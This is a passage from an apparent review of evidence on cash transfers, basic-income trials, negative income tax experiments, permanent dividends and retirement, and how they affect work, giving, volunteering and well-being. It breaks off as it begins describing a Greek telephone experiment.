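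Savings could also change the result, because people haven't yet used that money to take time off, but recipients saved very little. The researchers consider changes in net worth from a loss of $2,000 to a gain of $5,000 over the three years. If recipients had saved $5,000 of their $34,200, they would have had about $9,700 a year to use, and the household figure would rise only from 28 cents to 33.

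These numbers are surprisingly close to the 31 cents that Golosov and colleagues estimated for the poorest quarter of American lottery winners. They assumed that winners spread their prizes evenly over their lives, whereas the trial's researchers could observe what people did with the money.

The trial's participants didn't spread their payments over later years as the usual model predicts. Under that model, someone who gets $1,000 a month for three years should save about 90 percent of it and live on only about $95 a month more than before. Participants' households instead earned about $270 a month less and reported spending $284 a month more. The match between the lottery and trial figures therefore depends on lottery winners treating a prize as lifelong wealth and trial participants treating each payment as money for the current month. This is plausible for young people with tight budgets,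 but a permanent payment might produce a different response.

Other recent American trials paid less and mostly found no clear effect on work, as Vivalt and colleagues recount. Residents of Chelsea, Massachusetts, who received $400 a month for less than a year did not work noticeably less, and neither did mothers who got $333 a month in a trial called Baby's First Years. In Compton, California, payments averaging $450 a month for two years moderately reduced other income. These results are consistent with the larger trial in Illinois and Texas. If the Baby's First Years mothers spent the money as it came, their estimated earnings response per dollar was similar to the one in that trial. At a similar rate, a third of the money would produce a change that a study can easily miss.

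### Where the hours went

Participants used a phone app to record their activities in 15-minute blocks on one randomly chosen weekday and one weekend day in most months. They also answered surveys about their usual activities. The diaries showed that work fell by 1.4 hours a week, almost the same as the fall in survey answers about hours worked, so recipients probably did work a little less and weren't just reporting their hours differently.

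Leisure increased most, followed by travel other than commuting and a miscellaneous category. Comparing their results with economists' forecasts, the researchers estimated that social leisure rose by about 0.9 hours a week and solitary leisure by 0.5. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. The best reading of the diaries is therefore that the added time went mostly to leisure, though this isn't firmly established. On average, the forecasters had predicted about one hour less work and eight hours more leisure a week, without explaining where the other seven hours would come from.

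Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small changes in childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement. Half the sample lived with children, so the study would have detected a large rise in unpaid care. A companion paper on the same families found that parents spent more money on their children, but that the effects on parenting and on the children themselves were limited.

Participants also recorded who they were with. Recipients spent no more time with friends or children than the comparison group. The only change that stood out before the correction was that recipients spent less time with their boss.

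### Volunteering, gifts and politics in the American trial

The diaries show no detectable change in community engagement or in caring for people outside the immediate family, and the surveys show none in volunteering, helping or looking after elderly relatives. The surveys covered usual habits, so they should have picked up occasional volunteering that the diaries missed. The researchers claim to rule out small changes in childcare, but not in these activities. Since recipients freed up only about 11 minutes a day, they probably spent at most a few more minutes a day helping others.

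The evidence on gifts is less clear. The comparison group spent $278 a month on a category that combines gifts and loans to family, donations to charity, small debt payments and other items, and recipients spent $34 more. Even if the whole increase had been gifts, it would be less than 4 percent of the extra money. But reported spending, savings and lost earnings account for only about 56 cents of each extra dollar. If the rest was spending that people forgot to report, this category could have taken up to 8 percent.

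In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that the payments did not affect political participation or engagement either. They could rule out an effect as large as the usual gap in turnout between people whose incomes differ by the amount of the payments. This matches the Swedish lottery results, though the recipients here were much poorer. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* report that recipients became slightly warmer toward their state governor, who had nothing to do with the money, and toward their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

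In interviews, nearly all recipients said the money had not changed how politically active they were. Those who did become more active often gave other reasons, mainly the people they knew. One recipient had met a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic and started going to political events with the friend's circle. This is only one case, but it shows volunteering leading to political activity through a personal invitation. Cash might free up time for such events, but it doesn't provide the invitation.

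### The German trial

The German project, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, gave 107 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from mid-2021. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which campaigns for basic income, paid for it with private donations. More than two million people signed up. The researchers limited the study to people who lived alone, had a net income between €1,100 and €2,600 a month and were not long-term unemployed. They sorted those who completed a first survey into groups of 32 similar people and drew two recipients from each group, which makes estimates from a small sample more precise. The other 1,580 people in the selected groups were the comparison group.

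This group was better off than the American one. About 94 percent worked for pay, averaging 37 hours a week, and they had savings. The payment raised their household income by 46 to 110 percent, and nobody had to share it.

In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) asked participants about their jobs and also checked social security records. Recipients were almost as likely to have a job as the comparison group, with an estimated difference of minus 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers can rule out a change of more than about 5 points either way. The share working full-time was 5 points lower among recipients and the share working part-time was 3 points higher, though neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Both groups increased their hours over the three years, but recipients did so by less, and they reported working 1.3 hours a week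 less than the comparison group.

Their pay before tax also grew more slowly. Social security records show about €54 a month less in take-home pay, €42 less in income tax and €25 less in the employee's share of social contributions, a total of about €120 a month, or 10 cents for each euro of the payment. The American figure for individuals was 16 cents, and the German margin of error includes both that figure and zero.

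### Friends, savings and gifts

German recipients reported giving more money to other people. In each survey for *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) asked participants how much they had donated to charity in the past six months and how much money they had given family and friends. The comparison group gave €62 a month in total. Recipients gave about €92 a month more, or between 7 and 8 percent of the payment.

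Most of the extra giving went to people the recipients knew. Gifts to family and friends rose from €300 to €757 per half-year, and donations to charity rose from €73 to €170. Because the recipients lived alone when the trial began, nearly all the gifts went outside the household and count as prosocial contribution. Donations are a better measure of whether cash makes people support strangers, and the increase in donations took up only about 1.4 percent of the payment.

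Recipients gave away a larger share of their income than the comparison group, as well as more money. Based on the trial's income figures, they gave roughly 4.4 percent of their monthly income, counting the payment as income, while the comparison group gave roughly 2.6 percent. In this they differed from the Ethiopian housing-lottery winners, whose prize was much harder to share than cash.

The gifts were recorded only through a survey, in a study paid for by campaigners for basic income, and recipients might have exaggerated their giving to look generous. Bohmann and colleagues argue against this by noting that recipients' reports about work agreed with official records, and that recipients were no keener on basic income than the comparison group at the end. Both findings are reassuring about the general honesty of the answers, but neither tests the amounts people said they gave away, and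 generosity seems easier to exaggerate than a job.

Recipients also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, on top of 8.5, or 2 more hours after adjusting for differences that existed before the payments. They reported volunteering for 1.3 hours a week, compared with 0.9 in the comparison group. That 40 percent difference amounts to just over 3 minutes a day, and with 107 recipients the researchers can't distinguish it from chance. The plausible range runs from slightly less volunteering to almost an hour more a week.

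The recipients saved far more than the Americans did. They saved €779 a month, compared with €332 in the comparison group, so more than a third of each payment went into savings. About another €225 a month went on travel and leisure activities. Over the three years, the extra saving adds up to about €16,000 per person.

### Why the two trials came out differently

| | Illinois and Texas | Germany |
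|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 (comparison group: $50) | €1,200 (comparison group: nothing) |
| Recipients and comparison group | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
| Household at the start | three people on average | one person |
| Had a job at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Change in share with a job | −4.1 points | −0.3 points, not significant |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.3 | −1.3, not significant |
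| Share of payment saved | close to none | more than a third |
| Change in volunteering | none detectable | +0.4 hours a week, not significant |
| Time with friends | no meaningful change | +1.3 hours a week |
| Well-being | better in the first year only | better throughout and 18 months later |

The table shows the same estimated change in hours for both trials, although their summaries give opposite impressions of the effect on work. For employment, the range of plausible effects in the German trial extends to a fall of about 5 percentage points, so it includes the American estimate of a 4.1-point fall. The German trial had only 107 recipients, so four people leaving work would have moved its result by almost 4 points. The two employment effects may differ, but the German trial is too small to show that they do.

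If the German and American results do differ, income doesn't explain the difference well. Participants in the American trial who started above the poverty line seemed to cut their earnings more than those below it, and richer lottery winners cut theirs more than poorer ones. By this pattern, the Germans, who were better off, should have cut back more than the Americans. Their attachment to work may matter more than their income. Nearly all of them had a job at the start, so the payments could hardly have delayed a return to work, as they did for some people in the United States.

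Another explanation, offered by the German project, is that American workers have much less paid time off. Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *Has the dream of a basic income now been shattered?* points out that German employees get at least 20 days of paid holiday a year, while an American who has just given birth may have no income unless she returns to work at once. The American reduction of 1.3 hours a week comes to about eight and a half working days a year, less than half the German minimum holiday, so some American recipients may have used the money to take time off that German law already provides. This would explain why a new mother might stay at home for a few months. It fits less well with the fact that most of the American change came from job loss rather than shorter hours, and the project has an interest in playing the change down.

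Household type probably explains much of the difference in giving and saving. A thousand dollars shared among three people is $333 each, and Bohmann and colleagues argue that recipients with families had to negotiate how to use the money within a shared budget. A woman who lives alone on a steady salary can send her brother €75 a month without asking anyone. A mother of two in Dallas who spends the extra money on her children is also giving, but her spending counts as care within the household. Some of the apparently greater generosity in Germany therefore comes from counting only money that leaves the household as giving.

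The German researchers recruited only people living alone, so they can't show that living alone explains the difference. A fair test would pay singles and families the same amount per person in the same country. The way participants were recruited may also have affected the results. The Germans had answered a public call for a basic-income experiment, and about half favoured the idea. Most of the Americans had received a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. People who apply for a basic income may already have plans for the money.

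### Well-being that faded and well-being that lasted

In the American trial, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group in the first year. By the second year the difference was smaller and no longer significant, and by the end recipients were, if anything, slightly less satisfied. Vivalt and colleagues report the same pattern for stress and mental health.

The German gains in well-being lasted. Over the three years, mental health improved by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43, and a combined index of well-being by 0.38. Eighteen months after the last payment, the index was still 0.36 standard deviations above the comparison group's. The gain in satisfaction with income faded, more like the American results. It halved during the trial and mostly vanished afterward, apparently because recipients got used to the money.

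Recipients' sense of purpose in life also rose, by 0.25 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This measure is the closest to Keynes's worry about people who don't need to earn, but the result is less solid than the others. Half the difference comes from a decline in the comparison group. Without adjusting for each group's starting level, the effect is about half as large and only weakly significant. The result also doesn't show how people find purpose without a job, because nearly all the recipients kept theirs.

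Sample size may explain the disagreement over jobs, but it can't explain this one. The German effects on mental health and life satisfaction are four to six times their standard errors, and the American researchers could rule out a mental health gain larger than 0.03 standard deviations. But the German effects are also strikingly large. Swedish lottery winners gained only about 0.03 standard deviations in life satisfaction for every $100,000, and the German recipients got €43,200 in total. Bohmann and colleagues checked whether the comparison group was disappointed at losing the draw, which would exaggerate the effects. They found that the group's satisfaction had moved much like that of other Germans in a national survey.

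One suggested explanation is that Americans who left work lost the routine, company and status that come with a job, and that this offset the benefits of the money. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because only about 4 in 100 recipients were out of work because of the payments. To cancel an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations, each of those four would have had to become unhappier by about 7 standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

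Sharing the payment within a family could explain why the American gain was smaller, but not why it disappeared in the second year while the money kept coming. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since the first American year began in November 2020 and extra cash may have helped more than usual then.

Savings seem the most promising explanation to measure next. The Americans spent the money as it arrived and ended the trial with about as much wealth as the comparison group. They also knew throughout the final year that the payments would stop. The Germans had built up savings, and 72 percent of them mentioned better financial security when asked, in an open question, what the money had done. Those savings would still have been there 18 months later. The researchers put more weight on changes in how recipients lived, such as longer sleep and more time with friends, and the trial can't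 separate the two explanations. If savings explain the lasting benefit, it should fade as people spend them.

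## Older and longer-lasting cash payments

The American and German trials stopped after three years, and their recipients lived among neighbours who got little or nothing. A payment that lasts for decades, or that reaches everybody in a town, might change what people expect of each other as well as what they can afford. There is less evidence on such payments, and much of it is old. It starts with five experiments that the US and Canadian governments ran between 1968 and 1980, one of which included an entire town.

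### Why the payments shrank as people earned

All five experiments tested a negative income tax, under which

payment = guarantee − (tax rate × earnings)

In the Canadian experiment, known as Mincome, a family of four with no earnings got the full guarantee of $19,500 a year, in 2014 Canadian dollars (Calnitsky and Latner 2017, *Basic Income in a Small Town*). The tax rate was 50 percent, so a family that earned $24,000 got $19,500 − $12,000 = $7,500, for a total income of $31,500. Earning another $6,000 would have cut the payment by $3,000 and left the family only $3,000 better off. Payments stopped at earnings of $39,000, where half of earnings equals the guarantee.

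This family therefore had two reasons to work less. It had an extra $7,500 (an income effect), and it kept only half of any extra earnings (a substitution effect). So dividing the fall in earnings under a negative income tax by the payment doesn't give a marginal propensity to earn comparable with the Swedish or American lottery figures. The payment also rises automatically when a family works less.

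The designers hoped to separate the two effects by offering different families different terms. But a lower tax rate with the same guarantee also raises the payment, so they still needed a model of how people choose their hours.

The substitution effect can encourage work when a negative income tax replaces a programme that cuts benefits more steeply as people earn. Many welfare programmes of the time cut benefits by close to a dollar for every dollar earned. A mother who moved from one of these to Mincome kept 50 cents of each dollar instead of almost nothing, so taking a job became more attractive. Riddell and Riddell (2024), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, found this pattern in Denver and Manitoba, where single parents who had been on welfare before the experiment worked more once they could get the negative income tax.

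### The five experiments and the old consensus

Widerquist (2019), in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, lists the terms of each experiment.

| Place | Years | Guarantee, as a share of the poverty line | Payment lost per extra dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 50–125% | 30–70 cents |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970–72 | 50–100% | 30–70 cents |
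| Seattle and Denver | 1970–76, a few families to 1980 | 75–148% | 50–80 cents |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 75–100% | 40–60 cents |
| Manitoba (Mincome) | 1975–78 | C$3,800–5,800 a year at the time | 35–75 cents |

Most families had the guarantee for three years, and some in Seattle and Denver had it for five. A small group there expected it for twenty years, which would have been a rare test of a long-term guarantee, but the government cancelled the twenty-year plan in 1980.

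In the published estimates Widerquist collected, husbands in families with the guarantee worked 0.5 to 9 percent fewer hours than husbands in the comparison groups. The average reduction was between 5 and 7.9 percent in three reviews of the American experiments. Wives worked 0 to 27 percent fewer hours, and single mothers 15 to 30 percent fewer. Many of these women already worked few hours, so even the larger percentages came to about five full-time weeks a year at most.

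Economists came to describe these effects as small and usually not statistically significant. Newspapers and many members of Congress took a harsher view. The *Rocky Mountain News* claimed that the payments sapped "the recipients' desire to work", and a report that they had raised the divorce rate in Seattle and Denver further damaged the payments' reputation.

Widerquist, who supports basic income, gives several reasons not to treat the estimates as a forecast for a whole country. Most of the families had incomes near the poverty line, so the guarantee was large compared with what they could earn. One simulation suggested that a national programme would reduce work by 1.6 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in the Gary experiment, although simulations depend heavily on their assumptions. If many people cut their hours at once, employers might also raise wages and draw some of them back. Most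 of the fall in work came from people taking longer to find their next job, as in the recent American trial, and few if any stopped working for the whole experiment.

### Recovered records and larger effects on work

For more than forty years, much of the Canadian data sat on paper in an archive.

Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, used that archive to re-examine the results for two-parent families. The study has since come out in the *Journal of Public Economics* (Dolan, 2026, *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*).

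The two researchers dropped two cities because the payment and comparison groups differed before payments began, even though people had been assigned to them at random. In Seattle, men in the payment group were earning $159 a month less than men in the comparison group, at a time when the average was about $390. The whole comparison group joined in December 1970, but half the payment group joined between August and October 1971. In between, Boeing nearly collapsed and the city's unemployment rate peaked at 14 percent. In Gary, men in the payment group were 6 percentage points more likely to have a job before payments began, and steel mills there started laying people off midway through enrolment.

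In New Jersey, the original analysts kept only 693 of the 1,357 families and only the middle two of the three years. The families they kept had stayed married and answered most interviews. The re-analysis uses all the families and the full period. In Manitoba, the government closed Mincome without paying for any analysis, and researchers later digitised only part of the Winnipeg data. Riddell and Riddell entered the rest by hand, including couples who had separated and about 260 families who joined late. This increased the sample by 65 percent, to 821 couples.

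| Change compared with families not offered the guarantee | Hours worked | Share with a job | Share with a job, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Manitoba | −26% | −17% | −7.0 |
| Women, Denver | −21% | −22% | −6.2 |
| Women, New Jersey | −36% | −32% | −4.8 |
| Men, Manitoba | −8% | −5% | −4.6 |
| Men, Denver | −10% | −6% | −4.6 |
| Men, New Jersey | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

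Men at the Pennsylvania site of the New Jersey experiment also cut their hours by 9 percent. The only earlier study of work in Winnipeg estimated a drop of about 1 percent for men and 3 percent for married women, but Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce its results or its sample.

The percentages for women look large partly because few of these women had jobs, only 15 percent in New Jersey and 41 percent in Manitoba. In percentage points, men and women in Manitoba and Denver left work at fairly similar rates. In Denver, men worked 173 fewer hours a year and women 101 fewer. In Manitoba, men worked 123 fewer hours and women 144 fewer, so a couple gained about 267 hours of free time a year, or 5 hours a week. That is much more than the Swedish lottery winners or the recent American recipients gained.

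These are also average effects of being offered the guarantee. Some of the families earned too much to receive any money, so the effect on the families that were paid was probably larger.

The result for Manitoba women doesn't depend on the recovered records, since Riddell and Riddell get almost the same estimates from the old public data. Their estimates for men from that data are also similar in size, but just miss statistical significance. The larger falls for women are therefore fairly convincing evidence about poor families in the 1970s, but they are less useful as a forecast because married women's hours have since become much less sensitive to pay and income. However, Riddell and Riddell point out that women who work very few hours still respond strongly, and those women are the most likely to qualify for a payment.

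### What the Manitoba couples did with the time

About two years into Mincome, interviewers asked Winnipeg husbands and wives about their marriages and housework. In the comparison group, 57 percent of women were satisfied with their husband's help around the house, 44 percent usually agreed with him about housework, and 75 percent were happy with their marriage. Among women with the guarantee, the first figure was 15.5 points higher and the other two were each 12 points higher. Men with the guarantee were 7 points more likely to be happy with their marriage, and both sexes were about 5 points more likely to call themselves happy in general.

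Riddell and Riddell describe the housework results as an increase in household production, but the questions measure satisfaction and agreement rather than hours. A wife may have been more satisfied because her husband did more, or because she was less exhausted after leaving a job and asked less of him. Either way, the couples seem to have got on better, which casts doubt on the old fear that the payments caused divorce. When Riddell and Riddell analysed the cities separately, they found a rise in break-ups only in Seattle, where the random assignment had failed, and no clear change in Denver or Winnipeg.

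Church attendance was the social activity that rose. Women with the guarantee reported attending about 20 percent more than women without it, while men reported no change. Interviewers asked about church because it was a large part of social life in Manitoba at the time.

None of this is prosocial contribution in itself. Housework and a happier marriage benefit people in the same household. Attending church is not work for others, although people there get asked to visit the sick or run a bazaar, and they give money. The women may well have done more volunteering and giving through church, but nobody measured it.

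*Life after Work* (2019) examines the reasons that people in the randomised part of Mincome gave for not working. The guarantee increased the number who were caring for someone or studying, especially among women, and moderately increased self-employment. The number who said they didn't want to work grew more, and the number who were unhappy with their job or its conditions grew most. Only health reasons became less common. Others would recognise care and study as useful, but these reasons don't show what people who left bad jobs did next, which matters most for judging contribution.

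### Dauphin, where the whole town could join

In Dauphin, a Manitoba town of just under 9,000 people, every resident could join Mincome on the terms described above. About a third of families had incomes low enough to qualify for some payment, though many would have received little. Between 18 and 20 percent of residents took part at some point. The programme offered three years of payments. Calnitsky and Latner date it to 1975–77, but *A Reanalysis of 'The Town with No Poverty'* (Green, 2021) gives evidence that some payments continued into 1979.

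Calnitsky and Latner counted a household as active in the labour market in any month when somebody in it earned a wage. In Dauphin this share fell from 75.3 to 60.6 percent, a drop of 14.7 points. It fell by 3.4 points among comparison households elsewhere in Manitoba. A third group had the same guarantee but lived scattered across the province, among neighbours without it, and its share fell by 11.6 points. The estimates follow by subtraction:

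total effect in Dauphin: 14.7 − 3.4 = 11.3 points

effect of having neighbours in the scheme: 14.7 − 11.6 = 3.1 points

The 3.1 points may be the most interesting result in the literature for a society in which everybody gets paid, because they suggest that people find it easier to leave work when others around them can too. One young married man said he had joined because "everybody else was."

The 3.1-point estimate is weak. The scattered group had only 45 households, and the estimate falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance in Calnitsky and Latner's own test. Their margins of error also appear to treat each household's months as separate observations. A household without wages in May will often have none in June either, so the true uncertainty is a good deal larger.

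The 11.3 points may be too high as well. Families chose whether to join, and a family that expected to lose income had the most reason to. One 58-year-old woman said her employer was going out of business, so she would probably have stopped earning even without Mincome. The Dauphin households were also older, with 39 percent headed by someone over 50, against 13 percent in the comparison group, so more of them were nearing retirement. Retirement can't be the whole explanation, because the largest fall, 18.6 points, was among young households, but the Dauphin sample had fewer than 30 of those.

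The town's reaction to Mincome is better documented than the hours its residents worked. In a survey of 407 participants in 1976, 98 percent said being on Mincome had never caused problems with people or businesses in Dauphin, and 93 percent had never felt embarrassed about it around people outside the scheme. When asked why they had joined, 35 of the 322 who commented gave a reason that implied working less. Twelve couldn't find work, eight were ill, disabled or old, eight wanted to care for family and seven wanted to study. Calnitsky and Latner emphasise that nobody described a life of pure leisure. But people are unlikely to write that on a form for the office that pays them, and Calnitsky and Latner's categories don't include volunteering or helping neighbours.

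Dauphin is best known for the economist Evelyn Forget's 2011 claim that hospital stays there fell by 8.5 percent compared with those of similar people elsewhere in the province. She suggested that the guarantee had reassured even residents who received nothing, because they knew it was there if they needed it. Green's reanalysis undermines this account. Hospital use in Dauphin was already falling towards the comparison group's level before Mincome began, and some of the biggest relative falls came after the payments had ended, when there was no longer a guarantee to reassure residents. Compared with the earlier trend, hospital use rose during Mincome. Green adds that this needn't mean worse health, as people may have used the money to take time off work for treatment they had delayed.

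### Payments without an end date: Alaska and the Eastern Cherokee

Alaska has paid a dividend to its residents every year since 1982, from a state fund built on oil revenue. The amount varies with the fund and state politics, and has typically been between $1,000 and $2,000 a person. Children get it too, so a family of four might receive $6,000 in a year.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

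The size of the payment explains part of this. Individual recipients in the recent American trial gave up 16 cents of their own income per dollar received. If Alaskans responded the same way, a $1,500 dividend would reduce a person's yearly income from other sources by $240, which is hard to see in a state's employment figures. Jones and Marinescu also point to local spending of the dividend, which creates jobs that can offset any withdrawal from work. Small trials do not capture this effect. Consistent with this explanation, employment held up better in industries that sell to local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. Some Alaskans may therefore work less because of the dividend even though total employment is unchanged.

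The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, has shared its casino profits among its members since the mid-1990s, whatever their income or employment. In the early years, each adult received about $4,000 a year. Researchers were already following a group of local children, some from Cherokee families and some not, so they could compare the two groups before and after the payments began. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) found that Cherokee parents did not work less. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of education by age 21 and made them 22 percent less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17.

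A casino also brings jobs to an area, which may have helped keep parents in work. The non-Cherokee neighbours could apply for those jobs too, so comparing the two groups accounts for some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

Akee and colleagues reported in 2020 that the payments didn't change how often parents voted, but that children from the poorer families voted more once they grew up. The result for parents fits the Swedish lottery evidence that money alone doesn't make adults more politically active. The result for children suggests that money can still affect voting through how they grow up, perhaps because they stay in school longer. A three-year trial would miss this effect.

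### Kenya's long trial

In the Kenyan trial, the charity GiveDirectly has promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for twelve years, longer than payments lasted in the other experiments described here. Adults in a second set of villages got the same amount for two years, those in a third set got a lump sum of about $500, and 100 villages got nothing.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared the villages after about two years. People had not reduced their total work. Some had moved from working for others to working for themselves, and the villages had more businesses, mostly outside farming. Villages promised twelve years of payments did clearly better than those promised two, although both had received the same amount by then. The difference must come largely from what people expected, since a family that knows the money will continue can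 commit to running a shop.

There is less evidence on community life. Many recipients who were promised long-term payments put money into rotating savings clubs, in which neighbours pay into a pot and take turns to collect it. This cooperation benefits other households, though each member expects to get the money back. Riddell and Riddell note in their review of cash programmes that the payments reduced hunger and improved health during the pandemic. Recipients also made fewer social visits then, which was sensible during an epidemic and is little guide to their behaviour in normal times.

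### Why cash can make poor people work more

The Kenyan result is consistent with evidence from other programmes. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, cash raised the amount people worked, their income, their spending and their psychological well-being. In richer countries, the effect on work has mostly been negative or close to zero.

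The income effect still applies in poorer countries, but extra money can also raise what an hour of work is worth. In an invented example, Grace earns $1 a day weeding other people's fields, when somebody hires her. With $200 she buys a sewing machine, and can then earn $3 on any day she chooses to sew. She is richer, which is a reason to rest, but a day off now costs her $3 instead of $1. If she works more days than before, the substitution effect has outweighed the income effect. Someone with savings or a bank loan would already have bought the machine, so the $200 would make that person richer without raising their daily earnings.

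Getting a job can also cost money. *Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers* (Ardington, Case and Hosegood, 2009) studied South African households in which an older relative began to draw a state pension. Younger adults there became more likely to work, often by moving away to find a job. The pension paid for the move and supported them until they earned enough, and the pensioner could look after the small children who stayed behind. A Mincome participant made a similar point about the cost of petrol and lunches in a low-paid job.

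The philosopher Charles Karelis offers a more speculative explanation, which Calnitsky and Latner describe. He compares poverty to having dozens of bee stings. Someone with one sting will go to some trouble to treat it, but someone with dozens may not bother, because treating one hardly changes how they feel. On this view, an extra dollar matters little to somebody with ten unpaid bills, and cash that clears nine of them makes it worth working to clear the tenth. This might also apply to poor people in rich countries, but the evidence there mostly points the other way. The Illinois and Texas payments didn't clearly lead more people to start businesses, and presumably few recipients were held back only by the price of equipment such as a sewing machine.

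## Retirement: what people do with free time and a secure income

A state pension is the most common form of regular unearned income in rich countries. Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, and the recent American and German trials ended after three years. A pension lasts for life, lets most recipients stop working, and goes to nearly everyone of the same age. Retirees therefore come closer than any other large group to not needing to earn a living, and their friends are free on weekdays too. But they are also getting older, and most have already had a full career.

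Older people are about as likely as adults in general to do formal volunteering, which means unpaid work through an organisation. *Does retirement affect voluntary work provision?* (Eibich, Lorenti and Mosca, 2022) reports that 37 percent of people over 65 in the United Kingdom volunteered, compared with 41 percent of all adults. The figures were 28 percent for both groups in Ireland, and 24 and 25 percent in the United States. In the European Union, 21 percent of people aged 65 to 74 volunteered, against 19 percent of all adults. Perhaps lack of time was not what kept people from volunteering. Or perhaps retirement does lead people to volunteer more, but age and illness reduce volunteering by about as much.

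### Telling retirement apart from ageing

Comparing retirees with workers of the same age doesn't settle whether retirement leads people to volunteer more. Sick people tend to retire earlier and volunteer less, which would make any increase look smaller than it is. People who care a lot about serving others may stay in their jobs longer and also volunteer more, which would shrink the apparent increase further. But some people who love volunteering may retire early to do more of it, which would make the increase look larger.

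In theory, retirement could either increase or reduce volunteering. If paid work and volunteering compete for the same hours, people should volunteer more after they retire. But people also volunteer to learn skills and make contacts for their careers, and often because colleagues ask them to. If those reasons matter most, volunteering should fall when they retire.

Researchers get around the problem by using pension ages, as outlined earlier. Among English men, the share who are retired jumps by 29 percentage points at the state pension age, so researchers essentially divide any jump in volunteering at that age by 0.29 to estimate the effect of retirement. If something other than retirement causes one percentage point of the jump in volunteering, the estimate will be more than 3 points too high.

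Few survey respondents are within a month or two of their pension age, so Eibich and colleagues used everyone aged 50 to 79. They assumed that, apart from any effect of reaching pension age, volunteering follows a smooth curve with age. This gave them far more data, but their results depend partly on the shape they assumed for the curve.

### Volunteering rises after retirement in most places

The researchers combined four long-running surveys, covering about 82,000 older people in 13 countries between 2009 and 2017. They counted only formal volunteering and left out people who were unemployed, disabled or keeping house.

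| | Did any volunteering in the past year | Volunteered at least weekly | Effect of retirement on men | Effect of retirement on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 40% | 18% | rise, mostly in weekly volunteering | rise, but less reliable |
| Ireland | 61% | 19% | rise, mostly in weekly volunteering | no clear change |
| United States | 38% | 15% (100 hours a year or more) | rise | rise |
| Denmark and Sweden | 24% | 12% | rise | rise |
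| Six Central European countries | 22% | 12% | rise | rise |
| Italy and Spain | 11% | 6% | no clear change | rise |

The percentages cover workers and retirees together. The Irish figure for any volunteering is probably too high, because it includes people who volunteer less than once a year and some who may have counted helping a neighbour.

Retirement raised the share of people volunteering by 10 to 20 percentage points in the English-speaking countries. In continental Europe, it raised the share by 5 to 10 points for men and 7 to 13 for women. These effects are large compared with the starting levels, and they support the idea that free time increases volunteering while growing older reduces it.

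The estimates for English men and for Americans of both sexes held up best under further checks. When the researchers narrowed the age range or allowed a more flexible curve, the estimates for men in continental Europe shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The estimates for English women fell considerably, and a test suggested that the method's assumptions don't hold for them.

The effect also seems to take time to appear in some groups. Among English and Irish men it was about the same however long they had been retired, but among women and Central European men it seemed to emerge only after three years or more. These estimates have wide margins of error. Still, if many people take that long to find something useful to do, the three-year cash trials may have ended before they did so.

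The evidence on couples is contradictory. Eibich and colleagues found that in the United States and in northern and central Europe, volunteering rose strongly when both partners had retired and fell when only one had. Another European study, described next, found a rise of 22 points among people whose partners were still working and no clear effect among those whose partners had retired. Both studies used the same European survey, so the difference probably comes from the analysis.

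### Surveys in 22 countries

Georganas, Laliotis and Velias (2022), in *The Best is Yet to Come*, studied whether retirement makes people more generous. They began with two European surveys that together cover 22 countries. The first covers about 86,000 people, each interviewed once. In the second, many participants were interviewed again every two years. The researchers compared people within ten years of their country's early retirement age, the first age at which they could claim a pension.

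Retirement raised the chance of doing any voluntary work by about 8 percentage points in the first survey and 9 in the second. Tracking changes in the same individuals gave an increase of 10 or 11 points. The paper describes the effect as about 10 percent, but the figure is in percentage points. Only 18 percent of people who hadn't retired volunteered, so a 9-point rise would increase the share who volunteer by nearly half.

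The rise in volunteering came mainly from women, people with a university education and people in good health. In the repeated survey, retirement made graduates 26 percentage points more likely to volunteer, while the effect on people with only secondary education was too small to distinguish from zero. There was no sign that retirees did more to care for people outside their household (childcare was not counted) or took part more in petitions and public consultations.

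One of the researchers' own checks casts some doubt on the method. They reran the analysis as if the early retirement age were one, two, three or four years earlier than it really was. If retiring at the real age caused the rise in volunteering, the effect should have weakened or disappeared. In the repeated survey, the effect was still 8 to 11 points at these false ages, much the same as at the true one. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people start to change their habits as retirement approaches, which may be true of informal help. But the estimates may also reflect a gradual difference between people in their fifties and people in their sixties, in which case the real effect of retiring is smaller than estimated.

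### A telephone experiment in Greece

Retirees may volunteer more because they have more free time, because they enjoy the other volunteers' company, or because retiring has made them care more about others. Surveys can't easily separate these reasons, so Georganas and colleagues tried to do so by giving people in Greece real choices about work and money. The study ran between April and September 2020 with 255 people aged 38 to 84, recruited through social media, word of mouth and local pharmacies. Three quarters took part by phone and the rest online.

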